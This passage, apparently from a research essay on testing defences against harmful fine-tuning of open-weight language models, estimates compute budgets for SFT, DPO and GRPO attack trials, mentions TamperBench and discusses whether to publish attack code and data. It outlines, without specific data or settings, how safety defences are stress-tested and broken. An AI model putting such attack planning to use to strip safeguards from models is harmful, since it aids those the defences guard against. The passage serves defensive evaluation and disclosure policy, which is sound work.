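The protocol is practical for a small model. Suppose a tester runs 40 trials each of SFT, DPO, GRPO, and SFT followed by GRPO on both the defended and undefended versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. On the timings above, each run takes about 1.5 processor-hours for SFT, 1.7 for GRPO and 3.2 for the combination. DPO would take about 4 if it needs 2.7 times as much compute as SFT. The trials would then take about 830 processor-hours. Running the best version of each attack another 29 times on the defended model would add 300, for a total of about 1,130, not counting evaluation and harmless training. This is within the range that Feng and colleagues give for turning a base model into an instruction-following one.

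Testing the attacks that need the least compute first would often save most of this computation. Forty SFT trials on the defended model take only 60 processor-hours, and if one succeeds, the developer can stop and improve the defence. Compute is a bigger problem for larger models, and *TamperBench* cut the search to 30 trials and at most two attacks for models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. A developer who lacks the compute to run the full protocol on a large model should declare a smaller class of attacks. Results from a smaller version of the model are only indirect evidence, since the larger one may know more and need fewer examples.

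Whether to publish the attacks is a harder decision. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that harmful datasets and working attack code could help the people the defence is meant to stop. It suggests keeping datasets private, using already public data, or using harmless subjects as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Wallace and colleagues published only a general account of their methods and did not release the attacked models.

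Secrecy also makes results harder to check. Qi and colleagues could find the weaknesses in RepNoise and TAR because the developers had released their models and code. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the gpt-oss attack exactly, so readers have to trust that it was as strong as the company says.

The risk of publishing an attack depends on what it adds to public knowledge. Ordinary SFT, DPO and GRPO are already public, so reporting that one of them breaks a defence gives attackers little help. Publishing the exact data, reward and settings that break a widely used model is more dangerous. Software researchers often delay publishing a flaw until the maker has fixed it, but a developer cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Delay is therefore most useful before release, when outside testers can attack the model privately and the developer can still change or withhold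 it. The developer can then publish the declared class of attacks, the resources used, the number of runs and the full results, and give the attack code and data only to researchers who need them to check the claim.
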